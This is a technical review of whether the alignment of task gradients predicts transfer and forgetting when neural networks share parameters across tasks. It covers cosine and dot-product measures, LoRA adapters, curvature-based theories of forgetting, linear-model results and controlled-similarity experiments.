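# Gradient direction as a measure of task similarity for sharing neural network parameters

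## Gradients, task similarity and shared parameters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. A task is a dataset together with its loss. When one network learns several tasks in turn, its designer must decide whether each new task will use and update the parameters an earlier task used or get its own. One proposal is to decide by comparing the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the average loss rises as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Under this proposal, two tasks should share parameters if their gradients point the same way and use separate ones if their gradients oppose each other.

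Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, wanted a network to "share parameters where gradient directions align" and to keep parameters separate where gradients oppose. They were writing about the gradients of single training examples, and they wanted to change training so that these would align more often. Other researchers have first compared the gradients of whole tasks and then used the result to decide what to share.

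### Learning tasks in sequence

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without full access to the data from earlier ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues note in *Beyond Static Models* (2026) that retraining a large language model on all the data each time new data arrives costs too much to do often, and keeping the old data can raise privacy problems.

The main problem is forgetting, the drop in performance on an earlier task after the network learns later ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual measures. Forgetting of task j is the network's best accuracy on it so far minus its current accuracy. Backward transfer is the average of a(k, j) − a(j, j) over the earlier tasks, where a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after learning task k. A negative value usually means forgetting. Forward transfer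 is the accuracy on a task right after learning it minus the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone. Papers differ on the signs. For example, *TreeLoRA* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the other order for backward transfer, so a lower value is better.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these effects can get. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on one subject at a time and tested it on four. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, training on maths raised the maths score from 82.0% to 84.4% but cut the logic score from 31.0% to 15.0%. The drop in logic is negative transfer. Interference is the same effect measured in the loss, where updates made for one task raise the loss on another. Training on code, however, raised the science score from 34.9% to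 38.4%. Training on the four subjects one after another left the logic score at 9.0%, compared with 34.0% when the researchers mixed all the data into a single run.

The effects were asymmetric and depended on the training method, and both points matter for any measure of task similarity. Science training lowered logic to 10.0%, while logic training left science roughly unchanged at 36.0%. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model generates itself, maths training raised science to 42.5% and logic to 33.0%. A claim that maths interferes with logic therefore needs to specify the training method.

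### Ways of sharing parameters

The simplest arrangement is to train one shared network on every task. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline. It trains one small add-on module for each direction of translation between text and human motion, on the whole sequence of datasets. The system doesn't need task labels for its inputs, but training on later tasks can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones.

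The add-on module is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which much recent work on continual learning builds on. The large weight matrix W stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer computes (W + AB)x instead of Wx. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 10, A and B together have 15,360 parameters, compared with 589,824 in W. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

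Adapters this small make it practical to give every task its own. The designer freezes each adapter once its task is over, so nothing can overwrite it. At test time, however, the system often does not know which task an input comes from. O-LoRA (2023), which also pushes each new adapter into directions the earlier ones did not use, adds all the adapters together. As *Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out, every adapter then influences every input, and irrelevant ones can spoil the result.

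One adapter per task may also be wasteful. In *When One Adapter Speaks for Many*, Dieudonné, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) train an adapter for each new task, then freeze it and train a single on/off switch with a penalty for leaving it on. If the switch ends up off, they discard the adapter and the task runs on the earlier ones. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects split into 20 tasks, they kept 6 or 7 of the 20 adapters with no loss of accuracy. On another 20-task benchmark, they kept 6 to 14, depending on the order of the tasks. The tasks in each benchmark all came from one image collection, so heavy overlap is to be expected, and the researchers concede that a discarded adapter might have held something a later task needed. *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (2026) describes partial reuse,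 in which a new adapter combines selected directions from earlier adapters with new ones.

Intermediate approaches share parameters within groups of tasks. Qian and colleagues arrange adapters in a tree so that similar tasks share a branch. Patapati (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, keeps one shared network but never updates two conflicting tasks in the same step. Tasks can also share some layers and not others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, train the tasks together for a while, find the layers where gradients conflict most often, and give each task its own copy of those layers. In one two-task image problem, two separate networks took 85.62 MB, one shared network took 42.81 MB, and the shared network with its high-conflict layers split took 43.43 MB.

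All of these approaches face a trade-off that Chen and colleagues describe, in which isolating tasks protects old knowledge but can weaken transfer. A designer who knew in advance which tasks would help each other would not have to isolate every task.

### Dot product, cosine and L1 distance

Most comparisons of gradients use one of three formulas. The dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖), and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the entries, |g₁ − h₁| + |g₂ − h₂| + …, and is zero only for identical gradients.

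The dot product is most directly linked to training, because its sign determines whether a small enough step on one task lowers or raises the other task's loss. Riemer and colleagues therefore define transfer between two examples as a positive dot product and interference as a negative one. Shi and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, which is equivalent because dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths does not change its sign.

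A toy network with two parameters shows where the formulas give different results. Suppose each task's loss is half the squared distance between the parameters and the task's ideal point, so its gradient is the current parameters minus that point. The ideal point is (0.6, 0.8) for task A, (1.2, 1.6) for task B, (0.8, 0.6) for task C and (−0.8, 0.6) for task D.

| Tasks | Current parameters | Gradients | Dot product | Cosine | L1 distance |
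|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | (0, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| A and D | (0, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) and (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| A and B | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.25 | −1 | 1.4 |

At the origin, the gradients of A and B point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 2. Their cosine is 1, yet their L1 distance is 1.4, almost as large as that between the perpendicular gradients of A and D. Because the L1 distance depends on length as well as direction, a method that relies on it can separate two tasks whose gradients point the same way. It can also group two tasks whose gradients point in opposite directions if both gradients are very short. Scaling each gradient to length 1 beforehand removes the problem.

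Published work uses the phrase "gradient similarity" for three different measures. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the dot product. Qian and colleagues refer to similar gradient directions but group tasks by L1 distance, which they consider more robust in high dimensions. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks training problems by cosine similarity. In a test where half the problems had random rewards, Yang, Du and colleagues found that cosine similarity separated good problems from corrupted ones more clearly than the dot product did.

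All three scores are also symmetric, so comparing A with B gives the same result as comparing B with A. The effects Zhu and colleagues measured between science and logic were far from symmetric, so no single score of this kind could have predicted both effects.

### What a gradient similarity depends on

The last two rows of the table compare the same two tasks, A and B, at different weights. At the origin, both ideal points lie in the same direction, so the cosine between the tasks' gradients is 1. At a point between the ideal points, the gradients are opposed and the cosine is −1. Gradient similarity therefore depends on the weights at which it is measured, and a paper that reports it has to state those weights. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, compute cosines every ten steps and average them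 over the last fifth of training.

The methods also differ in which gradients they compare. Shi and colleagues, like Zhang and Cheng, compare the gradients of two tasks' losses at the same weights, which measures whether one small step could serve both tasks. Qian and colleagues compute the gradient on the new task's data twice, once at the new task's current weights and once at the weights an earlier task left behind. They don't use the earlier task's loss, so the method needs only the old adapter and not the old data, which is usually unavailable in continual learning. In the toy network, however, the difference between the new task's gradients at two sets of weights always equals the difference between those weights, whatever the new task is. Real losses are less simple, but the example suggests that this kind of comparison partly measures how far apart two trained models are.

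Gradient cosines also depend on how many examples the tasks share. Zhang and Cheng trained models to predict properties of molecules and tested whether gradient cosines matched the correlations between the measured properties. On a set of drug side effects, where every compound had labels for every task, the match was very close (a correlation of 0.94). They then split the compounds so that tasks shared fewer and fewer of them. The correlation stayed above 0.65 when the overlap was above 40%, but dropped under 0.25 when it was below 30%. Their conclusion that gradients on disjoint data carry no information about how tasks relate is too strong as a general rule, because two large random halves of one task's data give nearly the same gradient without sharing an example. But when tasks share few examples, or none, as with maths and coding problems, a cosine mixes the relation between the tasks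 with differences in their inputs and with sampling noise.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients also depends on which parameters are included. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two entries belong to different layers, the gradients point in the same direction in one layer and in opposite directions in the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, found something similar in Qwen3 language models they trained on successive tasks. Average cosines were between 0.57 and 0.65 in every part of the models, yet about 85% of the layers with the most negative gradients were query and key projections, the matrices that determine which words attend to which.

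With LoRA adapters, the cosine between two tasks' gradients, taken over both adapter matrices A and B, can change even when the model does not. Doubling A and halving B leaves the product AB, and hence the network's behaviour, unchanged, but it halves the gradient for A and doubles the gradient for B. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) raises a similar objection to applying an older family of similarity measures to adapters.

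The measured cosine also depends on how many examples are averaged. Gradients of single examples are mostly noise. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-4 model, the gradients of different prompts have an average cosine of 0.003 with images and 0.018 for text alone. In a space with millions of dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient and to other noise, so it lengthens the gradients and lowers their cosine towards zero. Suppose two tasks have identical true gradients and the noise in one example is three times as long as the gradient. The measured cosine will be about 0.1 with one example per task, 0.5 with nine and 0.9 with 81. In the *GradAlign* experiments, Yang and colleagues computed the same cosines twice with different random seeds. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30 with 32 sampled answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79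 with 512. Patapati steadies the estimate with less computation by keeping a running average of recent gradients.

Noise also makes it risky to measure conflict by counting negative cosines. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compares all 6,216 pairs of 112 robot tasks and finds that 48–50% of them conflict. The average cosine is within 0.005 of zero, and random signs would give about the same share of conflicts. The signs were not purely random, though, since particular pairs tended to keep theirs on fresh data. The share also depended on the part of the loss being compared. For one penalty term alone, only 32–40% of pairs had negative cosines.

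Using gradient comparisons to decide what to share raises three questions. Does alignment, which describes only the next small training step, predict transfer or interference over a whole training run? How much computation does the comparison take when a model has already learned dozens of tasks and a new one could share with any of them? Can a method that takes less computation, such as comparing the tasks' inputs or their finished adapters, replace it?

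## What theory says about gradient alignment

The case for comparing gradients starts from a calculation about one training step. Let θ be the shared parameters, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of tasks A and B at θ. One step of training on B moves the parameters to θ − ηg_B, where the step size η is a small positive number. Over such a short distance A's loss changes almost in a straight line, so the change is roughly A's gradient multiplied by the movement:

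L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the dot product is positive, the step on B lowers A's loss. If it is negative, the step raises A's loss.

The largest term this approximation omits is ½η² g_Bᵀ H_A g_B, where H_A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Halving the step size η halves the main effect but quarters this term, so for small enough steps the sign of the dot product determines whether the step helps A. Larger steps can hurt A even when the gradients align. If the dot product and the curvature along g_B are both positive, the step helps A only while η stays below roughly 2(g_A · g_B) / (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B).

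Unlike the dot product, the curvature term changes when A and B swap places, because it then contains B's Hessian instead of A's. It may therefore be one source of the asymmetric effects that Zhu and colleagues measured.

Riemer and colleagues used this reasoning to define transfer and interference between pairs of training examples. If two examples use separate parameters, the dot product of their gradients is zero, so there is neither transfer nor interference between them. They therefore objected to methods that fight forgetting only by reducing weight sharing. They instead proposed minimising L(x_i) + L(x_j) − α (g_i · g_j), where α sets how strongly training favours weights at which the two gradients agree. Minimising this directly would require second derivatives, so their algorithm approximates it while replaying stored examples.

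Later work uses the same expansion. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) applies it to successive phases of a data stream. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, to explain why a language model forgot only modestly. The paper assumes that the tasks' gradients align on average, and concludes that, to first order, later updates do not harm earlier tasks on average. This conclusion does little more than restate the assumption, and individual pairs of tasks could still conflict.

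### Ignoring a gradient that conflicts

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, based a training rule on the sign of the cosine. The rule involves a main task, the only one whose performance matters, and an auxiliary task that might help the network learn it. At every step they compute both tasks' gradients on the shared parameters. They update those parameters with the sum of the two gradients if the cosine is zero or positive, and with the main gradient alone if it is negative. A weighted version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, or by zero when the cosine is negative.

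They illustrate the idea with one parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². θ starts at −20, where both gradients push it to the right, and the rule uses both until θ reaches 0. Past 0, the auxiliary gradient pushes θ back, so the rule drops it and the main gradient takes θ to 10. Minimising the sum of the two losses would give θ = 5.

With small enough steps, the weighted rule provably converges to a point where the main task's gradient, G, is zero. If V is the auxiliary gradient, the dot product of the update with G is ‖G‖² + max(0, cos(G, V)) (V · G). Neither term can be negative, so every sufficiently small step lowers the main loss until G is zero. The proof holds for any vector V, which matters in reinforcement learning, where some update rules are not the gradient of any loss. A second proposition extends the result to networks in which each task also has its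 own parameters. A third shows that the rule's combined updates may not be the gradient of any single loss either.

The theorem rules out lasting harm to the main task, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Du and colleagues give a counterexample in which the auxiliary gradient steers the parameters into a nearly flat region of the main loss. The main loss keeps falling throughout, but training takes longer than it would have without the auxiliary gradient. They also point out that a cosine of exactly 1 is uninformative, because adding a perfectly aligned gradient only makes the step larger. They attribute the gain to auxiliary gradients that partly agree with the main one and help the network learn features it will need later. A negative cosine doesn't prove lasting harm either, since a step uphill can lead out of a poor region of the loss. They suspect that this is rare in networks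 with many spare parameters, but they don't prove it.

The requirement that the step be "small enough" also causes a problem for continual learning. Near a minimum of the main task's loss, G is short while V may still be long. The largest step guaranteed to lower the main loss shrinks along with G, and at the minimum itself no step in any direction lowers it. A network that has just finished training on an earlier task is roughly at such a minimum for that task.

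### Forgetting when the earlier task is at its minimum

Suppose training on task A ends at θ_A, and training on B then moves the parameters by a total of δ. The rise in A's loss is approximately

L_A(θ_A + δ) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀ H_A δ

The first term depends on the slope of A's loss and the second on its curvature. At a minimum of A's loss, g_A is zero, so the first term vanishes and the forgetting depends on how far the parameters move and how sharply A's loss curves in that direction. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) derives the worst case from this. If the parameters move a short distance ρ, A's loss rises by at most about λρ²/2, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply.

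A two-parameter example shows how little we can infer from the cosine here. Task A has the loss ½(10x² + y²), which curves ten times as sharply along x as along y. Task B has the loss ½‖θ − b‖², which is smallest at θ = b, so training B to convergence always ends there.

| Current parameters | B's ideal point b | A's gradient | B's gradient | Cosine | A's loss now | A's loss after training B to its end |
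|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | undefined | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | −1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, −0.9) | −1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

In the first row the cosine is slightly positive, so a rule based on its sign would share the parameters. With a step size of 0.01, the first nine steps on B lower A's loss from 0.05 to about 0.045. By step 20 the loss is above its starting value, and it ends at 0.5. Over the whole move from (0.1, 0) to (0, 1), the slope term changes A's loss by −0.1 and the curvature term changes it by +0.55.

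The second and third rows start at A's minimum, where A's gradient is zero, so the cosine is undefined for both versions of B. The two ideal points are equally far away, but moving to one raises A's loss ten times as much as moving to the other. The increase in the steep direction exactly equals Cosentino's worst case for a curvature of 10 and a distance of 1.

Measuring the cosine after a first step doesn't help. The last two rows show the same two cases after one step of size 0.1, and the cosine is −1 in both. More generally, after one small step on B from A's minimum, A's gradient is about −ηH_A g_B, and its dot product with B's gradient is about −η g_Bᵀ H_A g_B. This is negative for any task B whose gradient has a component along which A's loss curves upward. So just past A's minimum, the cosine is negative for practically every new task, and its sign doesn't distinguish tasks that harm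 A a lot from tasks that harm it a little. The dot product still reflects the difference, at −0.9 against −0.09 here, because it includes the length of A's gradient.

Real networks have millions of directions, and A's loss curves sharply along very few of them, but a new task's updates can still fall disproportionately along those few. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained image classifiers on one part of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then on another part. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the new task's update lay along the 0.06% most sharply curved directions of the old task, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. This concentration caused roughly a thousand times as much forgetting as a random update of the same length. They call it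 adversarial alignment because the new task's updates behave like an attack on the old task's weakest points.

They also compared approximations of the old task's loss during training on the new task. The second-order approximation tracked the early rise in loss well but later underestimated it, so higher-order terms mattered too. The first-order approximation, which is computed from gradient dot products, captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted that the old task would improve.

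Adversarial alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights left by the old task, because training tends to produce weight matrices dominated by a few directions. The new task's gradients and the quantities that determine the old task's curvature both pass through these matrices, which pushes both into the same small subspace. Their theory predicts a strong effect in networks with two or more layers and none in single-layer networks. The proof covers only linear networks, the first step of training on the new task, and new data made by randomly rotating the old inputs. Within those limits, the result weakens any simple link between task similarity and forgetting, because much of the forgetting comes from the network rather than from how the two tasks relate.

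The same account gives a different explanation of why gradient projection methods work. These methods remove from each update the directions that earlier tasks used. Peng and colleagues argue that they work mainly by keeping updates away from sharply curved directions, and hardly at all by avoiding conflict with the old gradients. In their experiments, projection cut the amplification from about a thousand to about a hundred. They then added a second projection, computed from the signals that flow backwards through the network. Across three existing methods and three benchmarks, it reduced forgetting by a further 8.1 percentage points and raised final accuracy by 5.9 points on average.

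A network is not always at a minimum of the old task's loss, though, and Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured how much that matters in small networks that each learned pairs of two-class image problems. When the network had learned the old task well, with 97–99% average accuracy, the old task's gradient was 2–7% as long as the new task's. In runs with separate outputs for each task, where forgetting was slow, the size of the curvature term had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 with forgetting. The slope term's correlations were between −0.29 and 0.04, too weak to be useful for prediction, although the term still made up a quarter to a third of the total effect.

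A small convolutional network that reached only 78% accuracy gave a different result. The old task's gradient was 94% as long as the new task's when the tasks had separate outputs, and 38% as long when they shared outputs. With separate outputs, the slope term made up 57% of the damage and predicted forgetting better than curvature did (0.43 against 0.17). Comparing gradients thus seems to give usable information about an earlier task mainly when the network has not finished learning it. When forgetting was fast, though, curvature was the better predictor even in this network (0.73 against 0.00 for the slope).

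In Kwapong's well-trained networks, the length of H_A g_B, the quantity that arises after one step in the example, was a good predictor of forgetting. Averaged over the first 20 steps on the new task, it predicted the ranking of forgetting with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. In the half-learned network, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.19. Computing H_A g_B requires either the old data or a stored summary of the old task's curvature, whereas the cosine needs only the old gradient. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian that can be estimated from gradients of the model's predictions.

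The curvature account is also local, since it assumes that the Hessian at θ_A still describes the loss where training on B ends. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that a 2020 bound on forgetting of this kind is uninformative once the weights have moved far. It nevertheless reports a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in networks whose weights did move far.

### Task similarity in linear models

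Linear models are simple enough that researchers can calculate forgetting over a whole sequence of tasks and test whether similar tasks should share parameters. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give each task an ideal weight vector w*. A model with p parameters learns the tasks one after another, from n examples each, where n is smaller than p. For each task, it makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the examples exactly. Its error on a task is the squared distance between its weights and that task's ideal weights. Two tasks are similar if their ideal weights are close.

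For two tasks, with r = 1 − n/p and no noise in the data, the expected forgetting of the first is

(1 − r) (‖w₁* − w₂*‖² − r‖w₁*‖²)

More similar tasks cause less forgetting here, and sufficiently similar ones cause negative forgetting, where learning the second task improves performance on the first. If both ideals have length 1, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at the starting weights of zero equals the cosine between their ideals. By the formula, the second task helps the first only if that cosine exceeds 1 − r/2, which is always at least a half. With r = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.5, the error on the first task is 1 before training, 0.5 after learning it and 0.75 after learning the second. Sharing parameters whenever the cosine is positive would therefore lose half of what the model had learned about the first task in this case.

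With more tasks, similarity can increase forgetting. Lin and colleagues consider four tasks, of which the last two have nothing in common with the first two, and vary the distance between the first two. In their formula for forgetting, the weight on that distance is proportional to r³ + r² − r, where r is one minus the ratio of examples per task to parameters. When the weight is negative, making the first two tasks less alike reduces forgetting. Lin and colleagues describe the weight as negative, but this is true only when r is below about 0.62, which requires each task to have at least 38% as many examples as there are parameters.

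Lin and colleagues suggest that varied early tasks widen the set of features that the model learns. The formula also gives a simpler reason, because forgetting is the final error minus the error right after learning. If task 2 is unlike task 1, the model learns task 2 less well at first, so it has less to forget. With r = 0.5, each unit of squared distance between tasks 1 and 2 adds 0.25 to the error on task 2 right after training on it, but only 0.19 to the combined error on both tasks at the end of the sequence. Total forgetting falls by 0.06, even though the final model is worse. This is consistent with their other result, that the final model's average error always falls as tasks become more alike.

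The pattern carried over to a convolutional network trained to tell handwritten digits apart. Having more digits in common reduced forgetting when there were two tasks, but with four tasks, more digits in common between the first two increased it. The linear model can't show the curvature effect, however, because its inputs vary equally in every direction. The error on each task therefore curves equally in every direction, and weight movements of the same kind and length are equally harmful.

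Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, move from linear regression to general convex losses, but they obtain upper bounds on forgetting instead of exact values. Their bounds never decrease as the distance between two tasks' ideal weights grows. They acknowledge that such bounds can't capture cases where less similar tasks cause less forgetting. They also cite conflicting theoretical results on the effect of similarity. One 2021 study found that, in an approximation of very wide networks, forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. Another 2021 study found that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity.

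Part of the disagreement comes from the word "similar", because two tasks can have similar inputs or call for similar outputs. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates the two. A few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs of each task. One number, ρ_a, is the correlation between the ways that two tasks turn hidden variables into inputs, and another, ρ_b, is the same for outputs. A linear network learns task 1 and then task 2. On average over random tasks, with many more inputs than hidden variables, the results are

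transfer = ρ_a (2ρ_b − ρ_a)

retention = 1 − ρ_a² (ρ_a² − 2ρ_aρ_b + 1)

Transfer measures how much learning task 1 improves performance on task 2 before any training on task 2. Retention measures how much of the improvement on task 1 remains after training on task 2. For both, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse. The bracket in the second formula equals 1 minus the transfer, so the loss of retention is the squared input similarity multiplied by the error that remains on task 2 after learning task 1.

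In this model, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at zero weights is about ρ_a times ρ_b. This product loses the important distinction between the two similarities.

| Input similarity ρ_a | Output similarity ρ_b | Cosine at zero weights | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

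Two pairs of tasks can have the same cosine of 0.5, yet one can show good transfer with almost no forgetting and the other no transfer with complete forgetting. With a cosine of 0, outcomes range from harmless to worse than never having trained. The harm occurs when familiar inputs need new outputs. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a network trained on handwritten digits. Scrambling the pixels between tasks left retention high, while changing the mapping to the outputs pushed both transfer and retention below chance. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reports that in a model where researchers could set the overlap of features directly, there was almost no forgetting when features did not overlap, whatever role they played in each task.

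The model can also be used to work out how much of the network tasks should share. Suppose each task uses a random fraction α of the network's input units. This replaces ρ_a with αρ_a in both formulas, as though the inputs had become less alike. Transfer is best with full sharing (α = 1) if the outputs are at least as similar as the inputs, and otherwise with α = ρ_b/ρ_a. Retention is best when α is close to zero, so that the tasks hardly overlap. If the similarities are unknown and all values between 0 and 1 are treated as equally likely, transfer is best on average at α = ¾, but the network still forgets a good deal at that level.

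## Experiments in which task similarity is controlled

Tasks from real applications differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether similarity or something else caused a gain or a loss. An experimenter who controls similarity can vary it in steps while holding the rest fixed, and so measure whether it helps or hurts and how the effect changes with the degree of similarity. These experiments use artificial tasks and small networks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models.

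### Turning a task into its opposite

Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, measured both gradient cosines and forgetting while varying a second task from identical to the first to its reverse. The network is a simulated circuit of 40 points, with resistors joining random pairs. Two points receive input voltages, the voltage at a third is the output, and training adjusts the resistors' conductances, which act as weights. In task A, the target output is 1 for inputs (1, 0) and 0 for inputs (0, 1). In the second task, the targets are α and 1 − α, so it is the same as A when α = 1 and the reverse when α = 0. Ibrahim tried five values of α, trained for 300 steps on each task, and computed the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at several checkpoints during training on A.

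At α = 1 the gradients pointed the same way at every checkpoint and the network forgot nothing. Forgetting increased as α fell and was greatest at α = 0, where the gradients pointed in opposite directions. In one run, A's loss rose from 0.081 after training on A to 0.494 after training on the reversed task. The cosines varied a good deal at intermediate values of α, which Ibrahim attributes partly to gradients becoming very small near a compromise between the tasks.

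The physics of the circuit may explain this more fully. If both inputs were 1, every point in the circuit would be at voltage 1. Because voltages add, the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must sum to 1. So the network learns only one number, its output p for the input (1, 0). Training on A pushes p towards 1 and training on the second task pushes it towards α, so the two gradients always lie along the same line. Their cosine is 1 when p is below α and −1 when p is above it. The reported losses fit this explanation. A's loss is (1 − p)², so a loss of 0.081 means that p is about 0.715. The reversed task's loss, p², should then be about 0.51, which is the figure Ibrahim gives.

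At α = 0.5, the same two tasks look perfectly aligned early in training on A but perfectly opposed once p passes 0.5.

A gradient cosine that can only be 1 or −1 also doesn't measure how much the tasks differ or how long the network trains on them. Ibrahim paired A with 20 random second tasks on each of ten circuits. The difference between the second task's two target outputs had a correlation of −0.935 with forgetting, compared with −0.691 for the initial gradient cosine. Forgetting increased with training time. For the fully reversed task, where the cosine is always −1, average forgetting was 0.21 with 300 steps per task, 0.52 with 1,000 and 0.78 with 3,000. Much of the apparent retention in the short runs came from the network not having learned the second task, whose final loss was 0.195 with 300 steps and 0.013 with 3,000. Forgetting also depended on the circuit's layout. It averaged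 0.53 in small-world circuits, which have tight local clusters and a few long-range links, and 0.23 in scale-free circuits, in which a few points have most of the links.

Ibrahim also found that a tenth of the resistors accounted for 77% of the total change during the second task, and that these were mostly the ones that carried the most current for task A. Peng and colleagues reported a similar result in image classifiers, where new updates fell disproportionately on the directions to which the old task was most sensitive.

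### When forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity

In the resistor network, both tasks use the same inputs and the same output, and making the tasks less similar always increased forgetting. When the second task can also have new inputs, forgetting is often greatest at intermediate similarity.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two experiments whose results seem to contradict each other. In the first, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and was then trained on a second pair of classes. It forgot less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the second, a network was trained on two animals and two objects together, and then on a new pair from one of those groups. This time it forgot more about the classes similar to the new pair.

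Their explanation is that similarity depends on how the network represents the images as well as on the images themselves. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so its representations of the two are fairly similar. A network trained on both represents them differently, so training on one interferes less with what it learned about the other. To test this, they blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar second task in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

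They also derived this in a model in which only the last layer changes during the second task. The change in the network's output for an old image is then a sum over the new images, where each term is the overlap between the two images' features times the network's error on the new image. If the features don't overlap, every term is close to zero. If the tasks are identical, the errors are already small and training on them only continues the old training. Forgetting is therefore worst when familiar inputs need new answers, as in Hiratani's model.

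Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, also found that forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity, in two-layer networks. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a similar peak in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the second task shuffles part of each image. On a scale from 0, where the tasks are identical, to 28, where the second task shuffles every pixel, forgetting peaked at around 16 to 24.

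In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) studied a network that learns its second task through a LoRA adapter. They used a teacher-student model, in which a fixed teacher network labels random inputs and a student network learns to reproduce the labels. Each task has its own teacher, and the researchers set the correlation c between the two teachers' first-layer weights. At c = 0 the teachers respond to unrelated features of the input, and at c = 1 they respond to the same features. The student learns task 1 by ordinary training. Its first layer is then frozen, and it learns task 2 through an adapter and a new set of output weights. In the limit of very many inputs, the researchers could compute the error on both tasks exactly throughout training, and simulations with 1,000 inputs matched these calculations.

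How forgetting varied with c depended on how far training on task 1 had gone. If it stopped before the student's hidden units had each settled on one of the teacher's features, forgetting peaked at intermediate c, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. With 40 times as much training on task 1 and different starting values for the output weights, the units did settle, and forgetting fell as c rose when the methods were compared at equal progress on task 2. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after the shorter training on task 1 and just as much after the longer training.

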